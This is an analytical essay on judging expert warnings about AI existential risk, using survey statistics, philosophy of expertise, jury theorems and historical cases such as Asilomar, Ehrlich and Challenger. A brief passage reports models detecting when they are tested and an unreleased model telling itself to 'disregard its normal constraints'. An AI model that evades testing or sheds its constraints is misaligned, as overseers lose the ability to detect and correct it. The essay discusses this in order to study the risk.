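Coxon had a good answer to the accusation about money. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, which someone seeking drama would be unlikely to volunteer. Hinton gave up his job at Google. But others can't give the same answer. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, and Christiano accepted a position at OpenAI. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and his company went on building AI.

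Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Some have given away their savings because a preacher announced the date of the apocalypse. The better critics also don't dispute the sincerity. Jacobin accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Marcus thinks some of the companies do too. A company could benefit from sincere warnings just by hiring people who are likely to give them.

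Many people with nothing to sell say the same things. The median AI researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, and answering a survey can't raise a company's share price. The fears are also older than the products. Jacobin notes that they were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. Commercial interest therefore can't be the main source of the worry, though it may affect which worried people get a large audience.

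People who offer reassurance can have commercial motives too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, puts the chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 at 0% and suspects those who say otherwise of hidden motives, according to Стандарт's *Шефът на Nvidia с прогноза за 2030*, a Bulgarian account of his CBS interview. In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, Hinton replies that Huang "wants to sell more chips". If Huang would say 0% regardless of the real risk, we learn nothing about the risk from his estimate.

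Huang could still be right. Guerrero-Saade and most of the superforecasters have no obvious interest in selling chips, and they aren't convinced by the warnings either. Huang is also right that "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026), but a figure of 0% isn't scientific just because it comes from a chief executive, either.

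Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve the most weight. An employee gains little by announcing that his company has no plan for aligning the technology it is trying to build. Hubinger is also in a good position to know whether such a plan exists, whereas nobody can observe the probability of extinction. His admission is probably better evidence than the 10% estimate that made the headlines.

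### How a number becomes news

Some news reports misattributed Hubinger's 10% estimate. The Chinese report on Hinton's BBC interview attributed it to Coxon, and the summary above the Los Angeles Times article attributed it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". Hinton's comment then looked like another estimate of 10%, although he was answering a question about Hubinger's. A reader could easily conclude that three experts had each arrived at the same figure, when only Hubinger had put it forward.

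The best-known figures from that autumn also answer different questions:

| Speaker | Event | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano | AI takeover | If developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Huang | AI destroys the world | By 2030 | 0% |

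A journalist who reports every number correctly still has to choose whom to quote. Hanania writes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. If a journalist called five of these researchers at random, the chance that at least one would say 25% or more is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, and the chance that at least one would say 1% or less is the same. There is a 56% chance that the five would include both kinds, which would let the journalist choose between an alarming headline and a reassuring one.

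Readers then choose what to share. According to paddo, Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the posts in which the safety researcher Jan Leike announced his resignation from OpenAI. A researcher who puts the risk at 3% and plans to stay in her job is unlikely to reach that many people, so how often people hear an opinion is a poor guide to how many researchers hold it.

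## When agreement among experts is evidence

Even with a perfect count of researchers' opinions, we wouldn't know how far to trust them. A layperson who hears experts disagree can try to judge the issue or the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that philosophers have mostly favored judging the experts, because someone without training is unlikely to settle a question on which experts disagree.

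The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use:

- the arguments that the experts give
- how many other experts agree with them
- other people's assessments of their expertise, including degrees and prizes
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Laypeople can easily find arguments about AI risk, but they often can't check the technical claims. Goldman suggests that they watch how each side handles objections. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent answers none, she probably knows more, although a quick and polished reply may only show that she is used to debating. This test doesn't favor either side on AI risk, because each side had answers to the other's main points in both the exchange between Carlsmith and Soares and the two-month adversarial collaboration.

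Prizes don't help much either in deciding which experts to believe, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award and disagree sharply about the danger. Other experts share Marcus's doubt that skill in AI makes someone an expert on everything a human extinction scenario involves. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News in September 2026, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily produce a virus that wipes out humanity. He says the steps must happen in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right environment. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, says very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons.

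Interests can distort research badly. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. People on both sides of the AI debate have something to gain. Goldman adds that a bias is hardest for outsiders to notice when a whole field shares it, because the colleagues who could vouch for an expert have the same bias.

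Alvin Goldman argues that track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because even people who can't predict an eclipse can see whether it happens. Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction. Short-range forecasts are a possible substitute, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on these was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk people saw.

Goldman also separates two senses of the word "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a field's main questions and can work out answers to new ones. In the weaker sense, an expert only has to know the evidence and what other researchers think of it. AI risk specialists are experts in the weaker sense. We are trying to find out whether they are also experts in the strong sense, so we can't assume it when we count their opinions.

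### Why numbers need independence

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If he has a thousand followers, then 1,001 people agree, but we have learned only one person's opinion. Once we know what the leader believes, a follower's agreement multiplies the odds that the belief is true by:

P(follower agrees, given that the leader is right) ÷ P(follower agrees, given that the leader is wrong)

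A blind follower agrees with the leader whether the leader is right or wrong, so the agreement doesn't change the odds that the leader is right. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80% of the time, as long as the rate is 80% in both cases.

If people do judge independently, a majority of them can be much more likely to be right than any one of them. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved this in 1785 for votes between two answers, one of which is correct. His theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that one voter being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. Under these conditions, the majority in a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75%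 of the time, and in a group of 59 about 94%. But if each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 59 is right about 6% of the time.

People can fail the independence condition without speaking to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, voters make the same mistakes if they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that accounts for this. In their version, even a very large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. If the evidence about AI risk had an 80% chance of supporting the right conclusion, a majority of a million specialists would be right about 80% of the time.

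Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?" has one, but a vote on it would hide the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters, which is about probabilities. Most of the specialists at the 2026 summit put the chance of catastrophe from any cause below one half, so they would presumably vote no, as would the superforecasters.

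For numerical estimates, Clemen and Winkler (1985) show in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose *n* equally accurate judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average from this many independent judges:

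*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors of the 59 people at the summit have a correlation of 0.3, their opinions count as about 3 independent ones, since 59 ÷ (1 + 58 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2. Averaging cancels only the errors that people don't share.

| Average correlation of errors | 59 specialists count as | 1,000 specialists count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
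| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the errors of 59 specialists have a correlation of 0.3, asking another 941 specialists would add almost nothing. Finding a few people who make different mistakes would be much more useful. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites a result by Robin Hogarth that less expert but independent judges can outperform better judges whose errors are correlated. In this example, five independent outsiders would do slightly better than all 59 specialists, even if each outsider's squared error were 50% larger on average.

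Nobody knows the real correlation for AI risk. The formula uses the correlation between specialists' errors, so to measure it we would have to compare their estimates with the right answers to many similar questions. Agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated. Ten good thermometers in a room all show about 20°C because the room is at 20°C, and their small errors may be unrelated. Disagreement doesn't prove independence either. The summit estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, but if the right figure were 1%, all 59 people's estimates would have been too high.

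### Followers who check

Most specialists first learned about AI risk from someone else, but that doesn't make their opinions worthless. Goldman himself describes a follower who listens to the leader's reasons, thinks of objections that the leader missed, and agrees only after finding answers to them. This follower could have noticed a mistake, so their agreement is evidence. Coady (2006) goes further in *When experts disagree*, arguing that the principle behind the guru example isn't true in general and offering a qualified defence of giving more weight to the view that more experts hold.

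Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he checked the answer first, it is more likely to be right than one nobody checked. Even if he only checked that Beth was good at logic, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is.

How much evidence a follower's agreement adds depends on how likely they were to spot a mistake. Suppose a new researcher reads a famous argument for high risk and has a 90% chance of accepting it if it is sound and a 60% chance if it has a serious flaw. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. If five such researchers checked the argument independently and all accepted it, their agreement would multiply the odds by about 7.6. If all five had the same training and would overlook the same flaw, the last four would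 add very little evidence.

Barnett defends a narrower version of Goldman's principle, in which an opinion adds no evidence if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already knew. In his example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people go by how they strut. Both methods are 90% reliable and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, we should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions all used the same method.

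The number of separate reasons for worry about AI may matter more than the number of worried people. A thousand specialists who all rely on instrumental convergence could all be wrong if that one argument fails. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if some had become worried through experiments on AI systems, others through studying competition between companies, and neither group's worry depended on the other's reasons. A survey that asks only for a probability doesn't show whether respondents share one reason or have several independent ones.

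### Testing the experts

Another approach is to give more weight to experts who have shown that they are good at this kind of judgement. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used method for doing this, called the classical model. Researchers have applied it to problems such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. It works like this:

1. The organizers choose test questions whose answers they know, or soon will, but the experts don't.
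2. For each question, experts give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer.
3. The organizers score each expert on statistical accuracy, meaning how well the answers fit the stated ranges, and on informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges.
4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and usually give no weight to anyone whose accuracy is too low.
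5. They use these weights to combine the experts' answers to the question they actually care about.

With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect one answer below her ranges, nine between the bottom of the range and her middle estimate, nine between the middle estimate and the top, and one above. An expert whose results are 2, 8, 9 and 1 gets an accuracy score of about 0.83 out of 1. If her results are 6, 5, 4 and 5, then 11 of the 20 answers fell outside her ranges. She scores about 0.00001 and gets practically no weight, however famous she is.

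The method depends on test questions that resemble the real one. A volcanologist who can estimate how past eruptions developed probably has some of the knowledge needed to forecast the next one. For AI, organizers could ask about next year's test scores, spending on computer chips, or how often a new model breaks its instructions. None of these questions tests whether someone can predict what superhuman systems would do, or how well people would contain them. The tournament's short-range questions didn't settle who was right, and for the same reason, using them as test questions would probably barely change the combined estimate of extinction risk.

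### Why the climate consensus is different

There are good reasons to trust the consensus among climate scientists, even though they are self-selected, like astronomers, and read the same papers and learn the same methods.

Climate scientists agree on a specific claim, that human activity is warming the planet, and researchers have measured that agreement in more than one way. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues published a study of the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers. About a third took a position on whether humans cause global warming, and 97% of those agreed that humans do. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman had surveyed earth scientists a few years earlier, and 75 of the 77 climate specialists who published mostly on climate change said that human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Counting papers and surveying scientists have different weaknesses,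 so it is reassuring that they gave similar results.

More importantly, climate scientists made predictions that could have failed. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere. Later measurements found both changes, whereas a brighter sun should have warmed both layers. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

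If carbon dioxide didn't warm the planet, these observations would probably have looked different and climate scientists would have had to explain why. Their agreement that it does is therefore good evidence, even though they aren't independent of one another. But they have no comparable consensus on how likely climate change is to end civilization, which is the closer parallel to existential risk from AI.

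### What AI experts agree on

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest equivalent in AI to the large international assessments of climate science. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, published in February, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The group is therefore probably less self-selected for worry than the attendees of a meeting on existential risk, even with Bengio as its chair.

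The experts agree that AI systems have improved quickly but unevenly, so a system that solves very hard mathematical problems can still fail at some simple tasks. They also warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. They think current systems couldn't cause a permanent loss of human control, but that the relevant abilities are improving.

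Experts disagree on whether future systems will escape human control. Some consider this implausible and others think it likely. The report is good evidence that a broad group of experts takes the possibility seriously, but it doesn't support the claim that careful people usually conclude that AI will go badly.

Since February, real incidents have added to the case for concern. One was the Hugging Face break-in. In another, which OpenAI disclosed in September, an unreleased model had told itself to "disregard its normal constraints", according to Scripps News. These incidents make it harder to argue that AI systems will always do what developers intend. But we can't infer from them how often such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe, because people noticed and contained it.

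| | Climate change | AI risk in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What experts agree on | Humans are warming the planet | AI is improving quickly, and developers can't fully predict or control its behaviour |
| Observations | Temperature records going back more than a century | A few years of experiments and incidents |
| Tested models | Projections that matched later warming | None that predict when misbehaviour becomes a loss of control |
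| Most disputed question | How severe the damage will be | Whether a loss of control is likely at all |

Climate researchers can also calculate how much warming to expect if nobody tries to reduce emissions. One reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) points out that AI has no such baseline. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask, so it is unclear what "no effort to reduce the risk" would mean. Christiano noticed the same problem with his own estimates.

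### Can these probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn little from any of these about losing control of superhuman AI. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts because they know how the frequency of impacts changes with size, but AI has no equivalent theory. Forecasters therefore have to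 rely on personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the persuasion tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record isn't enough to justify trusting these judgements, because it doesn't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the one who always reports the true probability had a 95% chance of scoring higher.

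That number applies when the two forecasters answer different questions about events of every probability. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if all the events had true probabilities below 1%. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. About 100 questions on events with true probabilities below 10% would probably be enough to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%. The argument therefore casts much more doubt on telling 1% from 0.01% than on telling 20% from 1%. But nobody has even 100 questions with known answers about events that closely resemble an AI takeover.

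Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a related objection in the CNN report. She says scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong, and compares claims that aren't to religious arguments. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is hard to falsify. Suppose you think a forecaster who says 10% and one who says 0% are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, you should still give the first forecaster a 47% chance of having been right (0.9 ÷ 1.9).

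The same problem affects anyone who says the risk is practically zero, because only a catastrophe could refute them. Both sides can do better by predicting earlier events, as the adversarial collaboration did with its question about what testers will find by 2030. Soares says the exact method of extinction is beside the point. Even if he is right, he could still say what we should expect to see before a superhuman AI exists.

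A government has to decide whether to let companies build more powerful AI, and either choice implies a judgment about whether the risk is high enough to justify stopping them, even if the government refuses to estimate it. Declining to give a number doesn't make the risk low, just as a doctor who can't say how likely a lump is to be cancer hasn't told the patient it is harmless.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Their essay discusses only reasons why forecasters' estimates might be too high. They say this is deliberate, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That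 may be a good principle for making laws, but we can't use it to judge whether the estimates are too high overall.

Often, a government only needs to know whether the risk is above some threshold. MacAskill's estimate that Americans would pay at least $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of extinction can provide a rough one, if we assume that the value of a reduction is proportional to its size:

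| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worthwhile if the risk is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest safety rule | $10 billion | 10% | 0.01% |
| Long halt to AI development | $5 trillion | 50% | 1% |

The costs and effects here are invented, but they show where the disagreement matters. The tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%) should both support the modest rule but disagree about the long halt. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive policies that only the higher estimates would justify. They also warn that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost anything. Governments also have to estimate how much a policy would reduce the risk, which may be as hard as estimating the risk itself.

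### Reading a claim of expert consensus

These questions apply to any claim that experts agree a catastrophe is coming. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. What exactly do the experts agree on? Look for the event, the deadline and any conditions, and check whether they agree on a probability or only that the subject deserves attention.
2. Who gave an opinion, and who was missing? Look at the response rate and the range of answers as well as the median.
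3. What did they believe before they entered the field?
4. How many separate lines of evidence do they rely on? A hundred people with one argument may count for less than five people with five.
5. What would they have seen if the danger were small, and would it have changed their minds?
6. How well have they predicted similar things that we can check?
7. Do experts in the other fields involved, such as virology or nuclear security, accept the steps that they are qualified to judge?
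8. How high would the risk have to be to change what you do? If every serious estimate is on the same side of that number, you can act without knowing which expert is right.

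## How expert warnings about other dangers turned out

Some expert warnings about dangers other than AI are old enough to check. For each one, it helps to ask who gave the warning, how they came to study the danger, how much other experts agreed, what happened, and whether precautions make the outcome hard to interpret.

### Gene splicing

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. As Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so Pollack feared that the bacteria could carry tumour genes into people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting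 the DNA into *E. coli*.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to stop the experiments that most worried the group, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied.

The idea that worried people selected themselves into the field is a poor explanation for the warning about recombinant DNA. Berg's own *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) points out that the people who raised the alarm were doing the research themselves and had every incentive to continue. Studying the evidence also calmed some of them. In January 1973 about 100 scientists reviewed whether known viruses cause cancer in humans and found no confirmed case, even though several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40. Andrew Lewis, a virologist who had pressed for precautions, said "we felt less concerned" after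 the meeting, but two years later he was still asking for stricter rules than most of his colleagues wanted.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume the research under safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, but they included James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the call to stop. Scientists disagreed about the danger itself much more than the vote suggests. According to Berg, some were certain that the research risked disaster, and others that it carried no risk.

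The US National Institutes of Health issued rules for these experiments in 1976. Those that seemed riskiest required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria. Only about one in 100 million of the weakened bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. Regulators began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. By 2004, Berg writes, scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health, and the overwhelming view was that those who had seen no risk were right.

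The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* credits the rules with avoiding potential problems. If the rules had stayed as strict as they were in 1976, we couldn't tell whether the bacteria were harmless or just well contained. Relaxing the rules made the outcome much easier to interpret.

Fredrickson insists that nobody should judge Asilomar by what biologists learned afterwards. He is right about whether the pause was sensible, because even a 5% chance of an epidemic would justify a short delay. But what biologists learned afterwards is the best evidence of how large the danger was.

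### The famines of the 1970s

Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. The first edition predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The revised edition of 1971 extended that period through the 1980s and predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s.

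Ehrlich was an entomologist, known to his peers for research on butterflies and flowering plants, according to Smithsonian Magazine. He writes that he had long understood the population explosion intellectually, but came to understand it emotionally during a taxi ride through a crowded part of Delhi. The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that his book sold more than two million copies and that he became the first president of Zero Population Growth, a campaign group. Despite the book's popularity, experts were divided, with some agricultural experts also expecting mass famine and economists such as Julian Simon thinking that human ingenuity would overcome shortages.

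Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, but not hundreds of millions, and the world death rate fell. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a hostile account of Ehrlich's career, gives a total of 1.1 million famine deaths for the 2010s.

New varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests, and warnings like Ehrlich's may have encouraged people to develop and plant them. We can still say his forecast was wrong, because he had said that hundreds of millions would starve whatever crash programmes anyone began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the death rate. If he had been less certain and put the chance of mass starvation at 30%, we would have learned much less about his judgement from the same outcome.

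People more often remember Ehrlich's bet with Simon, which is a weaker test. In 1980 Ehrlich bet $1,000 that the inflation-adjusted prices of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten would rise over ten years. *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports that prices fell by 36% and that Ehrlich posted a cheque in October 1990. But *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) finds that Ehrlich would have won most such bets on the same metals between 1900 and 2008. *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* (Lawn, 2010) adds that prices show how scarce resources are relative to one another, not how much of them is left.

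Ehrlich later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that included global temperature, air pollution in Asia and the number of species. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) says Simon refused because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare. The same objection could be made to the first bet, which was on the prices of tungsten and other metals. The famine forecast is the better test because it was about the harm Ehrlich feared.

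### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan warned that a nuclear war could freeze much of the world. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. The soot would block sunlight and crops would fail. Several of them had come to the question from planetary science, and Toon had written his doctoral thesis on climate change on Earth and Mars. So they had relevant expertise before they reached their alarming conclusion, although Sagan soon became a prominent campaigner.

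Their computer model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or oceans. In many of the wars they simulated, land temperatures dropped to between −15°C and −25°C. Three years later Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included the moderating effect of the oceans. They found much milder cooling, but still thought it could badly damage harvests. In 1991 members of the original group expected smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells to disturb the climate far beyond the region, but it didn't.

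Recent models, some by the same researchers, are alarming again. They suggest that a full-scale nuclear war could cool the planet by more than 5°C and starve about five billion people within two years. Fires in 100 cities might cool it by about 1°C for two or three years. The modellers have to assume how much soot the fires would produce and how much would reach the stratosphere, and critics dispute those assumptions.

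Over four decades, experts have revised their estimates of the effect both up and down, and nobody knows who is right. The warning was about what would happen if there were a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning is also conditional. If governments stop anyone from building superhuman AI, humanity's survival won't show whether Yudkowsky and Soares were right about what such an AI would have done.

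### Particle colliders and mistakes in the calculation

Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. They worried that the colliders would create a black hole, or that they would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. These ideas came from physicists' own theories, but the physicists who assessed the danger considered it negligible. Most of them also wanted the machines to run, which may have inclined them towards optimism, as is likely among AI developers. Critics suspect that AI risk research instead attracts people who are already worried.

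Their main argument was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon and the stars at enormous energies for billions of years without destroying them. One team used a version of this argument to calculate that the chance of a strange-matter disaster was below 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, accept that the physicists worked carefully, but they argue that a number this small can't be the real probability of disaster. It is the probability if the argument is sound. The argument could also contain a mistake, so the full calculation is:

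P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a disaster as one in a billion. You think there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the roughly one in a billion risk if the report is sound. Your estimate should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

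One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The RHIC calculation needed about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed, over a million times the risk it was supposed to measure. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that a hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it reached 15 megatons because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

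The RHIC argument did turn out to have a flaw. The laboratory had been running the machine and relying on the argument for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this by considering when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held.

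One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way in which it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

Independent arguments also help. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three, with the second and third needed only if the earlier ones failed. If each had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the study's two authors spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

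The same reasoning applies to people who are almost certain of doom. Suppose an argument about AI has a 10% chance of being seriously flawed, and you would put the risk at 5% without it:

| Risk according to the argument | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.00002% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 89.6% |

The middle estimate hardly changes. The lowest, which Thorstad gave in his review of Carlsmith's report, becomes 25,000 times as high, and in the bottom row the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 1% to more than 10%. Thorstad may already have allowed for mistakes in his own reasoning, in which case we shouldn't allow for them again.

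The result depends heavily on the 5%. Someone who would put the risk at one in a million without the argument would barely change the figure in the top row. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if a safety argument failed. Their method is therefore good at exposing overconfidence in either direction, but it can't show that a risk is high.

Both colliders have run for years without destroying anything. Ord and colleagues suggest guarding against wishful thinking in future assessments by having one team assess the risk objectively and another look for reasons the first is wrong.

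### The Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. On earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past rubber seals in the boosters. The worst leak had been on the coldest flight, and the forecast was much colder. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission confirmed that a seal had failed.

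The engineers had noticed the danger in their ordinary work and did not want the shuttle grounded for good. They had examined damaged seals from real flights, but their evidence wasn't conclusive. A seal had also leaked on one warm flight, which made it easier for the managers to dismiss the engineers.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance that the managers had made a mistake was much larger than 1 in 100,000, so their estimate of the risk should have been higher.

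We know the engineers were right only because NASA launched Challenger despite their warning. If NASA had waited for a warm day and the shuttle had returned safely, the warning would have looked like an expensive false alarm.

### Why these cases don't give a success rate

Ehrlich was a serious scientist who was sure of a catastrophe that didn't come, so the worry of serious scientists isn't enough to show that a danger is real. But Challenger shows that we can't dismiss a warning just because earlier warnings about other things were wrong.

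The cases also suggest that what specialists can observe before any disaster affects how accurate their warnings are. Thiokol's engineers had damaged seals to examine, and biologists could test their bacteria and relax the rules as they learned more. AI researchers can similarly study models that deceive their developers or escape their controls. But Ehrlich also had real data, on birth rates and harvests, and went wrong when he extended the trends. Predicting from today's AI incidents that humans will lose control also requires extending a trend.

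The share of these warnings that came true is almost meaningless as a starting estimate for AI, because it depends on which cases we count. Of the five, only the Challenger warning clearly came true, which makes the rate one in five. If we leave out nuclear winter because nobody has tested it, the rate is one in four. If we also leave out gene splicing because of the precautions, and the colliders because nobody would have survived to report a disaster, it is one in two.

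Choosing different cases would change the rate just as easily. Replacing the collider case with the warnings about New Orleans's flood defences before Hurricane Katrina would double the number of successes. The cases also aren't fully independent, since Ehrlich co-wrote a 1984 book about nuclear winter with Sagan.

Calculating how often specialists' warnings prove right would require a complete list of them, and nobody has one. People mostly remember a warning if a disaster followed or if a famous person was spectacularly wrong. If engineers once gave a dam a 3% chance of collapsing and it is still standing, hardly anyone will have heard of their warning.

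Even a complete list of warnings would be misleading, because successful precautions can make correct warnings look like false alarms. Suppose specialists give 100 correct warnings, and governments act on 80 of them and prevent those disasters. Someone who counts only the disasters that happened will find 20 and may conclude that 80% of the warnings were false alarms.

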